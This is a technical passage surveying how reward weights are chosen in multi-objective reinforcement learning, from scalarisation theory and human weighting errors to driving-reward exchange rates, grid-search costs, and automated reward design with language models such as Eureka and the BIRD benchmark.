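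The defence from randomness fails when the overseer averages scores, because the coin flip's score is then the average of the scores of the two policies it mixes and can never beat the better one. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) therefore recommends looking for policies in the dents of the front when the user has a non-linear utility, judges single episodes and wants a deterministic policy.

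An overseer may also care about several timescales at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary firm that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks every day for a month. On the worst task, the workers would take in about 17.5, 28 and 56 units a day, depending on their skill. Harm rises most steeply around 25 units in a day and around 400 in a month. Only the most skilled worker stays below 25 on that task, but even that worker would take in about 525 units over thirty days. Daily harm is therefore a reason to keep that worker on the task, while monthly harm is a reason to rotate. An equally weighted sum of the doses is lowest when the same worker does the worst task every day, so minimising it gives no reason to rotate.

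### The exact condition for a single reward

The theorem of Skalse and Abate mentioned earlier gives the exact condition for a Markovian reward to reproduce an overseer's ranking of policies by their expected discounted totals J₁, …, Jₖ. There must be constants w₁, …, wₖ, possibly zero or negative, for which

w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ

puts all policies, including the stochastic ones, in the same order.

This is because expected return is an average. A mixture of two policies has a return between theirs, so no reward can rank the mixture above both. Ranking policies by the lower of their two average scores does put the coin flip above both extremes, so no Markovian reward expresses that rule here. The only exception is a problem in which the same factor is lowest under every policy, so the others have no influence.

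This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' result, because they let the designer pick new weights for each target policy, whereas Skalse and Abate require one set of weights to order all the policies. With equal weights, the coin flip is optimal but scores no higher than a robot that always drives dangerously.

If the overseer's rule is a smooth function U of the totals, Skalse and Abate suggest training the agent on U directly by following its gradient. By the chain rule, each update is still a weighted sum of the factors' gradients, but the weight on factor i is ∂U/∂Jᵢ, which changes as the agent improves. With a smoothed version of "take the lower score", most of the weight goes to the factor with the lower score.

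### Chebyshev scalarisation

A common non-linear alternative is Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scalarisation. The designer sets a reference point z, with each zᵢ at or slightly above the best achievable total for factor i, and looks for the policy that minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ)

With z = (10, 10) and equal weights, the two extremes among the three deterministic policies each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The policy at (4, 4) is selected because its largest weighted shortfall is only 0.5 × 6 = 3. It is also selected for any other weight on speed between 0.375 and 0.625.

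Qiu and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy, deterministic or not, can be reached with some choice of Chebyshev weights. They also favour the Chebyshev method because it gives the designer finer control on flat parts of the front. If the robot can mix the two extremes, a Chebyshev weight of 0.3 on speed makes it drive fast in 30% of episodes, for an average of (3, 7). A weighted sum with the same weight gives (0, 10).

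Chebyshev scalarisation does not by itself ensure balance within an episode. Applied to averages, it ranks the coin flip, whose worst shortfall is 2.5, above (4, 4). An overseer who wants every trip balanced has to apply it to each episode's totals.

Chebyshev scores are also harder to train on. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms rely on an episode's value being the sum of the values of its steps, and Chebyshev scores do not add up this way. Suppose the reference point is (3, 3) and an agent earns (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next. The total matches the reference point, so the shortfall is zero. But if each step is scored separately with weights of 0.5, each has a shortfall of 1.5, for a sum of 3.

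### Linear and Chebyshev weights in practice

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared the two methods in two small game environments. They used a version of Q-learning that estimates each factor separately for every action and picks the action with the best combined score. They trained it once for each weight setting, varying the weights in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results over ten trials.

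In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine loses a point for every step it takes in search of treasure, and more distant treasures are worth more. The chosen version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a front that bends inwards. In Four-Room, the agent collects three kinds of shapes, with each kind treated as a separate factor, and nobody knows the true front. The table includes *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed reference point.

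| | Linear | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure: weight settings | 11 | 11 |
| Distinct solutions found, out of 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Hypervolume (true front: 801.84) | 777.66 | 779.28 |
| Four-Room: weight settings | 64 | 64 |
| Distinct solutions found | 12 or 14 | 9 or 11 |
| Hypervolume | 71.38 | 49 |

(For Four-Room, the paper's text gives the higher counts and its results table the lower ones.)

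In Deep Sea Treasure, the linear method found only the two ends of the front, as the geometry predicts, so nine of its eleven settings added nothing. This loss barely lowers hypervolume, because the two ends alone cover 97% of the true front's value. Chebyshev weights can in principle reach the solutions in between, but they found only one. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options instead of using weights, found nine of the ten solutions, so the environment was not too hard to learn.

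In Four-Room, the linear method found more solutions than the Chebyshev method and reached a 46% higher hypervolume. But 50 to 52 of its 64 settings, and 53 to 55 of the Chebyshev settings, either duplicated another solution or found none. Shah and Jeewa do not report duplicates and failures separately. A weighted sum should produce many duplicates. In the three-policy example, eleven evenly spaced settings would give five copies of each extreme and one tie. However, both methods also lost solutions they had found earlier in training, which the shape of the front cannot explain.

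*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that training is a large part of the problem. In its robot-control tasks, the updates for different factors pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. Adding the factors together before computing the update cancelled 60–65% of the learning signal. The paper's method computes and limits the update for each factor separately and applies the weights last. It found broader and better fronts than earlier methods, though it still weights the factors linearly.

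Some fronts have so few points that there is little room for dents. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses Chebyshev scalarisation to improve harnesses, the software that turns a language model into an agent, on two objectives at once. In one of its secure-coding experiments, the front contained only two harnesses in the early rounds, and by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives.

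## Why are good weights hard to guess?

Even if some choice of weights would produce exactly the behaviour an overseer wants, the designer still has to find it. Setting each weight according to how much its factor matters may not work, because a term's influence also depends on the size of its values. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) sets weights this way for a car that has to avoid obstacles while its rear wheels are sliding. Because the task is safety-critical, the term for distance from obstacles gets a weight of 0.8, while progress and an auxiliary term for comfort and stability get 0.2 each. Safety therefore has two-thirds of the total weight, but it may have more or less than two-thirds of the influence. A formula limits the range of the safety and auxiliary terms, whereas progress is the distance covered since the last time step, so its influence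 also depends on the car's speed and the length of a step.

### Importance and range

To compare factors with different units, decision analysts often rescale each one so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The weight on a factor is then the value of going from the worst level to the best, which analysts call the *swing*. If one unit of factor i is worth kᵢ and the options span Rᵢ units, the weight has to be

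wᵢ = kᵢRᵢ

If the range halves, the weight must halve too, even though the person cares about the factor as much as before. A reward in raw units uses kᵢ, which doesn't depend on the range. But a designer who has only judged what a change across the whole range is worth must divide that value by the range to get kᵢ, and someone with only a general sense of importance has no number to divide.

In *swing weighting*, an analyst asks a person to imagine an option that is at its worst level on every factor and to say which factor they would most like to raise to its best level. That swing from worst to best might get 100 points, and the person scores the other swings relative to it. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, argue that asking how much someone prefers one factor to another is not a well-defined question unless the ranges are given.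 They also report that their students say they understand swing weights, but go back to weighting by importance when they think they understand the factors.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on whether people adjust a factor's weight when its range changes. Direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Swing weights and weights from trade-off questions (how much of one factor would you give up for a certain gain in another?) did respond, but less than they should have. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment: 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Two other studies in Monat's review each averaged 0.34.

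Monat shows the possible consequences with a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is the best on everything except price. The table shows their total scores, with each factor rescaled to run from 0 to 10.

| Adjustment for range | Weight on price | $15,900 car | $16,000 car | $16,100 car |
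|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (index 0) | 0.70 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Partial (index 0.62) | 0.51 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Full (index 1) | 0.18 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 8.2 |

(Monat prints 0.3 for the most expensive car in the first row, but the weights and scores give 3.0.) Even if people adjust the weights as much as Fischer's participants did when swing weighting, a $200 saving outweighs a better car. Monat designed the example to give a bad result, and says that under-adjustment often makes no difference to the final choice.

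Fischer concluded that analysts should use swing or trade-off questions. Monat would instead let people keep their importance weights and change the scales, so that 0 and 10 stand for prices the buyer would consider terrible and excellent, whatever is on offer. Either way, someone has to know the relevant range, and it is harder to know for a reward than for a shortlist of cars. Before training, a designer may have little idea how much energy a robot will use, and the range can change a lot as the robot stops flailing and learns to walk.

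*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vacuuming robot whose reward might combine square feet cleaned, kilowatt-hours used and the force exerted by its motors. Knowing that cleaning matters most barely narrows down the weights, because the designer also needs to know how large each of these numbers tends to be. Equal weights can also fail. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), they are ineffective in Lunar Lander, a standard spacecraft-landing test problem, because the eight weights in its default reward have vastly different scales.

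### Rewards add up over time

People also tend to judge each situation on its own, although training maximises the sum of rewards over many moves. Booth and colleagues observed this when they asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to train an agent for Hungry Thirsty, the small board with food in one corner and water in another. More than half of the participants were doctoral students. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus offered for the ten best agents.

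The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write it as [a, b, c, d], the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. To check a participant's reward, they computed the best policy under it and tested whether that policy kept the agent fed for as many moves as the best policy under a reward of 1 when not hungry and 0 when hungry.

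They did this for every placement of the food and water. On the board of sixteen squares, the two are at least 3 moves apart and, because of the walls, can be as many as 9. (The first 12 participants had a larger board, with distances from 5 to 16, but the researchers changed it after seeing them struggle.) Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when the two were as far apart as possible. The simple reward was valid for every placement, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Almost all the participants (97%) added shaping anyway, and many also overfitted their rewards to particular algorithms or settings.

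Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by weighing how good each state is. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should get 1, that being both is worst and should get −1, and that being thirsty is worse than being hungry, and so chose [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. These judgements sound reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

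A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose thirst returns exactly ten moves after each drink, instead of at random, and the food is D moves from the water. A round trip then consists of four parts:

| Part of the trip | Moves | Reward per move |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Walk to the food | D | 0.3 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 − D | 1.0 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | D | −1.0 |

The total reward is 10.3 − 1.7D over 11 + D moves. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but never thirsty, so it gets 0.3 on every move.

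| Distance to the food | Reward for a round trip | Reward for drinking for as long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | −5.0 | 6.0 |

The trip is worthwhile at a distance of 3, but from 4 onwards the agent does better by never eating. (The −0.35 hardly matters, because a thirsty agent cannot eat and is hungry again one move later.)

Both options include 1 + D moves with reward b, so only the other ten moves differ. The round trip is better when

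(10 − D)d + Da > 10b

With a = −1, d = 1 and D = 9, this requires b to be below −0.8. Being hungry must score almost as badly as the worst state, because otherwise the agent has no reason to risk a long walk back while thirsty. A designer who considered only how bad hunger is would have no reason to choose such a low value. The inequality also agrees with Booth and colleagues' finding on another participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which was valid for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones. At a distance of 3, the left side is 6.85 and the right side is 5. At a distance of 9, the left side falls to 0.55.

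Such mistakes are also hard to spot in a finished reward. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), 11 practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 Hungry Thirsty episodes, with video clips, and then chose between pairs of rewards. When they saw only the reward numbers, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. One called it "very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess the outcome. The success rate rose to 93% when participants also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of the episodes matched the expert's. The sample was small, but inventing a reward should be much harder than choosing between two.

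### Exchange rates nobody has checked

A weighted sum determines how much progress makes up for a collision, whether or not the designer ever works it out. Knox and colleagues calculate this exchange rate by comparing three outcomes: finishing a trip, staying parked, and crashing halfway. Let G be the return for each outcome and p the chance of finishing. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

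p·G(finish) + (1 − p)·G(crash) = G(parked)

At this *indifference point*, there are p/(1 − p) completed trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. If a trip is L km long, the distance driven per collision is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L

Take a reward of 1 point per km, with a penalty of C for a collision, and a trip of 10 km. Finishing is worth 10, staying parked 0, and crashing halfway 5 − C. The first equation gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 5)/10, and the distance per collision is then

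((C − 5)/10 + 0.5) × 10 = C

so the car breaks even at one collision every C km. The length of the trip cancels out, since each km earns a point and each collision costs C. An overseer who wants at least a million km between collisions needs a penalty of a million. A penalty of 100 may feel severe next to the 10 points for a whole trip, but under it a car that crashes every 101 km still scores better than a parked one.

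One of the published rewards that Knox and colleagues analysed is for crossing intersections. It gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. They estimate returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash halfway, and −1 for a car that waits until time runs out. Trying to cross and waiting therefore have the same expected return at about five successful crossings per crash, or one collision every 110 metres.

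Of the nine rewards that could be evaluated, the strictest, for driving through crowds, scored driving and staying parked equally at one collision every 1.02 km. By a rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often. Seven rewards scored crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked, so parking would never be the better choice under them, however often the car crashed.

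One of those seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and multiplies collision damage by −0.00002. Knox and colleagues describe damage as running from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car completely loses only as many points as the car earns by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Moving entirely into the other lane loses 2 points, which is 100,000 times as many. The designers may have expected much larger damage values, in which case they also made a mistake about range.

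These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. An agent trained on these rewards would still have some reason to avoid crashing, since a crash usually ends the episode. In the CARLA example, the estimated return is 501 for crashing halfway and 1,003 for finishing. The small collision penalty becomes a problem when avoiding a collision means driving more slowly or not setting off.

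A common objection is that a realistic crash penalty would stop the agent from learning to drive. A beginner crashes constantly, so with a penalty of a million its best choice would be to stay parked, and it would never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and gradually raise it to its true value by the end of training, which is a form of shaping.

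In the example with 1 point per km, driving beats parking as long as the car covers more than C km per collision, so the designer would have to keep the penalty C below the number of km the car currently drives per collision. The reply is sound in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and list an experimental demonstration as future work. It does show that a penalty chosen so that a beginner could learn from it has little to do with how bad a collision is.

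Designers cannot easily look up the right penalty either. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), existing safety standards do not define safety in a way that designers can use in a driving reward. But some exchange rates between outcomes exist outside the field. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money so that they can be added without weights, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

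### Factors that overlap

When two factors measure partly the same thing, the reward counts the overlap twice. Knox and colleagues describe a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. A dent in the car triggers both, so the total penalty is larger than either weight suggests. Deleting the collision penalty would leave out injured pedestrians, and deleting the repair penalty would leave out ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other objects and repairs to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair penalty already covers it.

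In the traffic light reward of Zhang and colleagues, a car standing alone in its lane counts toward both queue and delay. Each term subtracts 0.5 points per reading, so the overlap at least doubles the car's penalty. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists separate penalties for lane invasion, deviation from the lane, deviation from the route and heading misalignment, and a single drift out of the lane could trigger all four. It also penalizes abrupt steering changes, fast steering changes and oscillating steering. A designer would have to add up most of the penalties in the table to find the total for one swerve.

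Factors can also overlap statistically without measuring the same thing. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, discuss this for composite indices such as university league tables, which are also weighted sums. They imagine a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one-third on each. One way to measure how much each factor really counts is its *effective weight*,

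eᵢ = cov(wᵢxᵢ, y) / var(y)

where xᵢ is the factor, y is the total score, cov is the covariance and var is the variance. The effective weights add up to 1 and describe how much of the variation in the total comes from each factor.

| Scores on the three factors | Publications | Teaching | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance, no correlation | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Publications vary more (variance of 7, against 1 for the others) | 78% | 11% | 11% |
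| Equal variance, teaching and administration correlated at 0.7 | 23% | 39% | 39% |

Standardising the factors removes the problem in the second row but not the one in the third. Paruolo and colleagues prefer Pearson's correlation ratio, the share of the variance in the total that would disappear, on average, if the factor were held fixed. Unlike an effective weight, it is never negative, and it also works when the relation between a factor and the total is not linear, as they often found in real indices. In the dean's example the relation is linear, so the ratio equals the squared correlation between the factor and the total. By that measure, teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications in the third row. (For the second row, the paper prints a squared correlation of 1/63 for teaching, but the formula gives 1/9, the same as the effective weight.) *Purely analytic composites*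 (2026) likewise notes that, in general, indicators with larger positive correlations contribute more to the variance of an unweighted sum.

An index designer may not be able to compensate by adjusting the weights. Paruolo and colleagues studied six real indices and found that in most instances, because of the correlations, no set of non-negative weights could achieve the stated importance.

Effective weights matter more for how the agent learns than for which policy is best under a reward, which they do not determine because they describe variation within a particular group. Training compares the behaviours the agent has tried, so a factor that is nearly the same in all of them gives the agent little to learn from, however large its weight. The stated weights can therefore be a poor guide to the result. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026),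 for example, putting 60% of the weight on syntax led to a lower syntax score than another version of the reward did.

### Correct weights that are slow to learn from

An agent may learn a policy much faster under one set of weights than another, even when that policy is the best one under both. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, 2022) studied this in a small grid where an agent that sometimes slips sideways has to reach a goal without falling into lava. They generated about 10 million rewards by giving each square a random value between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000, or 0.05%, made the intended policy optimal. They then trained agents for 10,000 steps on each of these, and the number of steps on which the agent favoured the right action varied widely.

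They also compared two correct rewards with only three weights, training agents for 100,000 steps on each. The first was the usual choice for this grid, and they computed the second with an optimisation method.

| | Usual weights | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | −0.04 | −0.0223 |
| Reaching the goal | +1 | +0.6119 |
| Falling into lava | −1 | −1 |
| Steps with the right action preferred | 83,666 | 88,364 |

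The optimised weights reduced the number of wrong preferences by 29%, from 16,334 to 11,636, but it would be hard to guess from their values that they are better. Relative to the reward for reaching the goal, the penalty for lava is 63% larger and the penalty for each step is slightly smaller.

Good weights are hard to guess partly because of the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When the gap is small, the agent needs very accurate estimates to tell the two apart. Sowerby and colleagues measured this gap in a corridor of 60 squares with the goal at the far end. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for other steps gave a gap of 0.0024. A penalty of 1 for every step instead gave a gap of 0.0485, about twenty times as large, although walking straight to the goal is the best policy under both.

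Extra rewards along the way do not always help. In the corridor, adding 19 evenly spaced subgoals and reducing the penalty at each from −1 to −0.7 made the agent learn more slowly than with no subgoals at all. The agent learned faster when the subgoal rewards instead rose towards the goal. These were tiny problems, and the main results are for one simple algorithm, Q-learning. But they show how a short training run can mislead a designer, because an agent that still performs badly when the run ends may have the wrong weights, or it may have correct ones and need more time.

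## How much does trial and error cost, and can the search be automated?

The cost of searching for good weights is the product of three numbers:

cost = weight settings tried × training runs per setting × price of one run

A reward with eight factors has seven free ratios, and trying seven values for each gives 7⁷ = 823,543 settings. One run per setting is rarely enough because training is partly random, so the same weights can give a good policy in one run and a bad one in the next. Researchers repeat training with different *seeds*, the numbers that start the random number generator. With five seeds per setting, the search takes 4,117,715 runs.

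The computing time per run depends on the task. The table shows how many years the whole search would take if the runs were done one at a time on the hardware listed. For the first two tasks, the time per run is the total computing time reported in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divided by the number of policies trained. The third time comes from *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) and is for an agent that races in the video game Gran Turismo 7.

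| Task | One run | Full grid, one seed | Full grid, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot arm | About 9 minutes on 8 virtual CPUs | 14 years | 70 years |
| Simulated humanoid | About 35 minutes on an H200 GPU | 55 years | 270 years |
| Gran Turismo 7 | About 10 days on an A100 GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4s | 22,500 years | 113,000 years |

With a thousand times the hardware, the one-seed search would take about five days for the robot arm and 22 years for the racing game. Designers therefore try fewer values, use fewer seeds or stop training early, and each shortcut makes the results less reliable. Ma and colleagues cut most of their runs to a fifth of the normal length. They say these agents had probably not finished learning but were usually good enough to compare.

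### Grid searches with one, two and three requirements

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how quickly good weights become rare as a designer adds requirements. Their agent has to reach a goal in a small video-game arena. They also wanted it to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and keep some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The reward was

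r = R − w₁·(not looking) − w₂·(in lava) − w₃·(no energy)

where R rewards progress towards the goal and each bracket is 1 when the agent breaks that requirement and 0 otherwise. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of R. At every setting they trained one agent for 3 million steps and then tested it on 1,000 episodes.

| Requirements | Settings tried | Settings that met the requirements and did the task well |
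|---|---|---|
| Looking at the marker | 7 | Many of those between 0.1 and 2 |
| Looking, avoiding lava | 49 | 2 |
| Looking, avoiding lava, keeping energy | 343 | 0 |

All seven settings in the first search met the looking requirement, which hardly interferes with reaching the goal. Avoiding lava interferes much more, and the agent ignores this requirement if the penalty is too small and neglects the goal if the penalty is too large. The second search found two good pairs, but in the third search neither remained good with any of the seven energy penalties.

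Good weights may still exist despite the 343 failures. On average, each value in the grid is about twice the one before, so a narrow range of good weights could lie between them. Each setting was also tried with only one agent, so some good weights may have failed by chance. Roy and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the weights during training, met five requirements in the same arena, but those agents trained for 10 million steps. Some of the 343 agents may have needed more training.

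### Tuning one weight at a time

A designer could avoid the full grid by trying seven values for the first ratio, keeping the best, and moving on to the next. For seven ratios this takes 49 runs instead of 823,543. It works if the best value of each ratio does not depend on the others.

In Roy and colleagues' search with two requirements, whether a value for one penalty worked depended on the value of the other. The two good settings were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. The grid also included 0.10 with 1.0 and 0.25 with 2.0, and both failed.

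| | Second penalty 1.0 | Second penalty 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First penalty 0.10 | Fails | Works |
| First penalty 0.25 | Works | Fails |

If a designer starts from either good setting and changes only one penalty to its value in the other, the resulting policy is bad. A designer who fixes the first penalty and tries all seven values of the second will find a good policy for only two of the seven possible values of the first. With any of the other five, all seven runs fail, and the designer may wrongly conclude that the second penalty is the problem.

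Penalties can interact because they act on the same behaviour. For example, a detour around the lava takes more steps, and on each of them the agent may also be penalised for looking away from the marker. Watching the agents should help the designer, because it shows more than whether they passed or failed. But with only one seed per setting, the designer may react to differences that are due to chance.

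### Checking weights without training

Training uses most of the resources, so a quick check of the weights beforehand could save a lot. Muslimani and colleagues tested such a check in their 2026 study of Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing problem with eight weights. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, compared 148 pairs of recorded landings and picked the better one in each. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, then watched 15 of the pairs and tried to find weights that matched the expert's preferences.

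The participants could change the weights as often as they liked. After each change, they immediately saw the return of both landings in every pair, so they could check whether the preferred landing scored higher. Nobody trained an agent during the session. Six participants also saw a summary score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the expert's judgement. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties and the reward agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs, the coefficient is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The same coefficient helped practitioners choose between Hungry Thirsty rewards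 in the 2025 study described earlier.

The coefficient is especially quick to compute for a weighted sum. Let Z(τ) be the list of factor totals for a recorded episode τ. The reward ranks τ₁ above τ₂ when

w · (Z(τ₁) − Z(τ₂)) > 0

The totals stay the same when the weights change, so a computer can check thousands of settings without training anything.

After the session, Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on each participant's final weights, using five seeds, and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

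| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |
| Landing success | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Standard error of landing success | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The difference in landing success is large, but the sample is tiny. With five participants, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 are possible only if one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four participants' weights almost never did. A second participant with that much success would have doubled the group's average. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, but they still made 44 adjustments on average.

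The default weights for Lunar Lander succeeded in every test. Participants chose weights that did much worse, even when they used the coefficient. Weights that a program learned from the expert's 148 comparisons reached 0.70.

The coefficient covers only recorded behaviour, so weights that rank every recorded landing correctly might still reward a trick that no recorded agent had tried. It also does not indicate how fast an agent will learn. When Ma and colleagues used it to predict which of two racing rewards would train the better agent, it needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than guessing. Their search for rewards had collected at most 40, so they doubt that filtering rewards by the coefficient helped much.

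### Letting a program choose the weights

A program can also run the whole loop of choosing weights, training agents and comparing results. Chiang, Faust and colleagues did this in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018) for a robot that has to drive to a goal without hitting anything. The reward had six factors: a constant for every step, distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, distance to the nearest obstacle, and arrival.

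Chiang and colleagues' program, AutoRL, gave the first batch of agents random reward weights between 0 and 1. It scored each trained agent by how often it reached the goal, used the scores to choose weights for the next agents, and kept the best weights at the end. It then ran a second search over the sizes of the neural networks. The researchers kept the two searches separate because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of things to tune. In buildings that the robot had not seen, the final policies were 26% more successful than the comparison methods, although the second search contributed to that as well.

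Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to four simulated bodies that learn to walk or stand up. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. The program fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to predict the scores of untried weights and the uncertainty of each prediction. It could then try weights with high predicted scores or very uncertain ones. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, tuning the weights with at least one of the two learning algorithms gave a score 489% higher than tuning settings such as the learning rate. The gains on the simpler tasks were fairly small.

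This search saved the designers' time, but probably not training runs. According to Muslimani and colleagues, rewards in this family of tasks typically have two to four factors. Four factors have three free ratios, so a grid with seven values for each ratio has only 343 settings.

Population-based training adjusts the reward weights while the agents are still learning. It trains a group of agents in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest, so no agent has to start from scratch. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes its use in simulated football to balance each agent's shaping rewards, with the aim of helping the team win. Because the weights change during training, a new agent trained only on the final weights may turn out differently.

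### Language models that write rewards

These programs can only reweight the factors they are given, whereas a language model that writes code can also propose new factors. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced a loop that many later systems have adapted. (The lead author is not the Ma of the Gran Turismo paper.) It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes 16 reward functions.
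2. A program trains an agent on each reward and scores it with a task metric that the designer has supplied.
3. The program selects the best reward and reports how each of its factors changed during training.
4. GPT-4 uses this report to write 16 new versions, and the loop repeats.

The report on individual factors is important because the task score alone doesn't show which part of a reward to change. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, training 400 agents for one task and 11,600 for all 29. This was feasible because their simulator speeds up training by up to a thousandfold.

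Eureka's rewards beat the existing human-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The researchers who built the tasks had written the human rewards, and the learning settings had been tuned to suit those rewards, so they were a strong baseline. But Eureka chose its winners from hundreds of candidates using the same metric that decided the comparison, and there is no record of how many versions the human designers tried. The result shows that a large search can beat expert rewards, but not that GPT-4 would choose better weights than an expert with the same number of training runs.

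One example in the paper is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object. GPT-4 started with the sum of a rotation factor and a distance factor. After several revisions, the reward was

total = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty

GPT-4 had also changed a constant in the rotation factor and the formula for distance. The new spin penalty looks like a mistake. It is 0 up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to 1 just above that, and then shrinks, reaching 0.08 at a speed of 1, so an object that spins very fast gets almost no penalty. The loop can easily keep a term like this because it selects rewards by how well the trained agent scores, regardless of whether each term does what its name suggests.

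### The BIRD benchmark

By 2026 there were many variations on this loop, and their results were hard to compare because each team used its own tasks, language models and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark, BIRD, and used it to compare six published methods, including Eureka, under the same conditions on 21 simulated tasks. Ten involve a robot arm, five are standard movement and balance problems, four involve helping a patient (for example, feeding them or scratching an itch), and two have a humanoid walk or crawl.

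Five of the six methods generated eight rewards in each of five rounds, so each of their searches trained 40 agents. The strongest was REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines rewards within each group. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. The sixth method, CARD, generates only one reward per round and used about a tenth of the training steps. It did worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest.

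The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off, using three of the methods and nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent from the point in training when its return was highest
- summarising the results for the language model
- ranking the rewards by task success
- showing the language model its last four turns

Advice on reward engineering, descriptions of the agent's behaviour and larger populations of rewards had no clear benefit. With 30 tests, about one choice could look helpful by chance, so the short list of helpful choices may include one that isn't. Still, adding a few simple choices to one of the existing methods produced two versions that ranked first and second overall.

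Later rounds produced smaller gains, which the benchmark's researchers attributed to the coefficient tuning mentioned earlier. In effect, much of the automated search is still weight tuning, with a language model guessing the numbers instead of a person.

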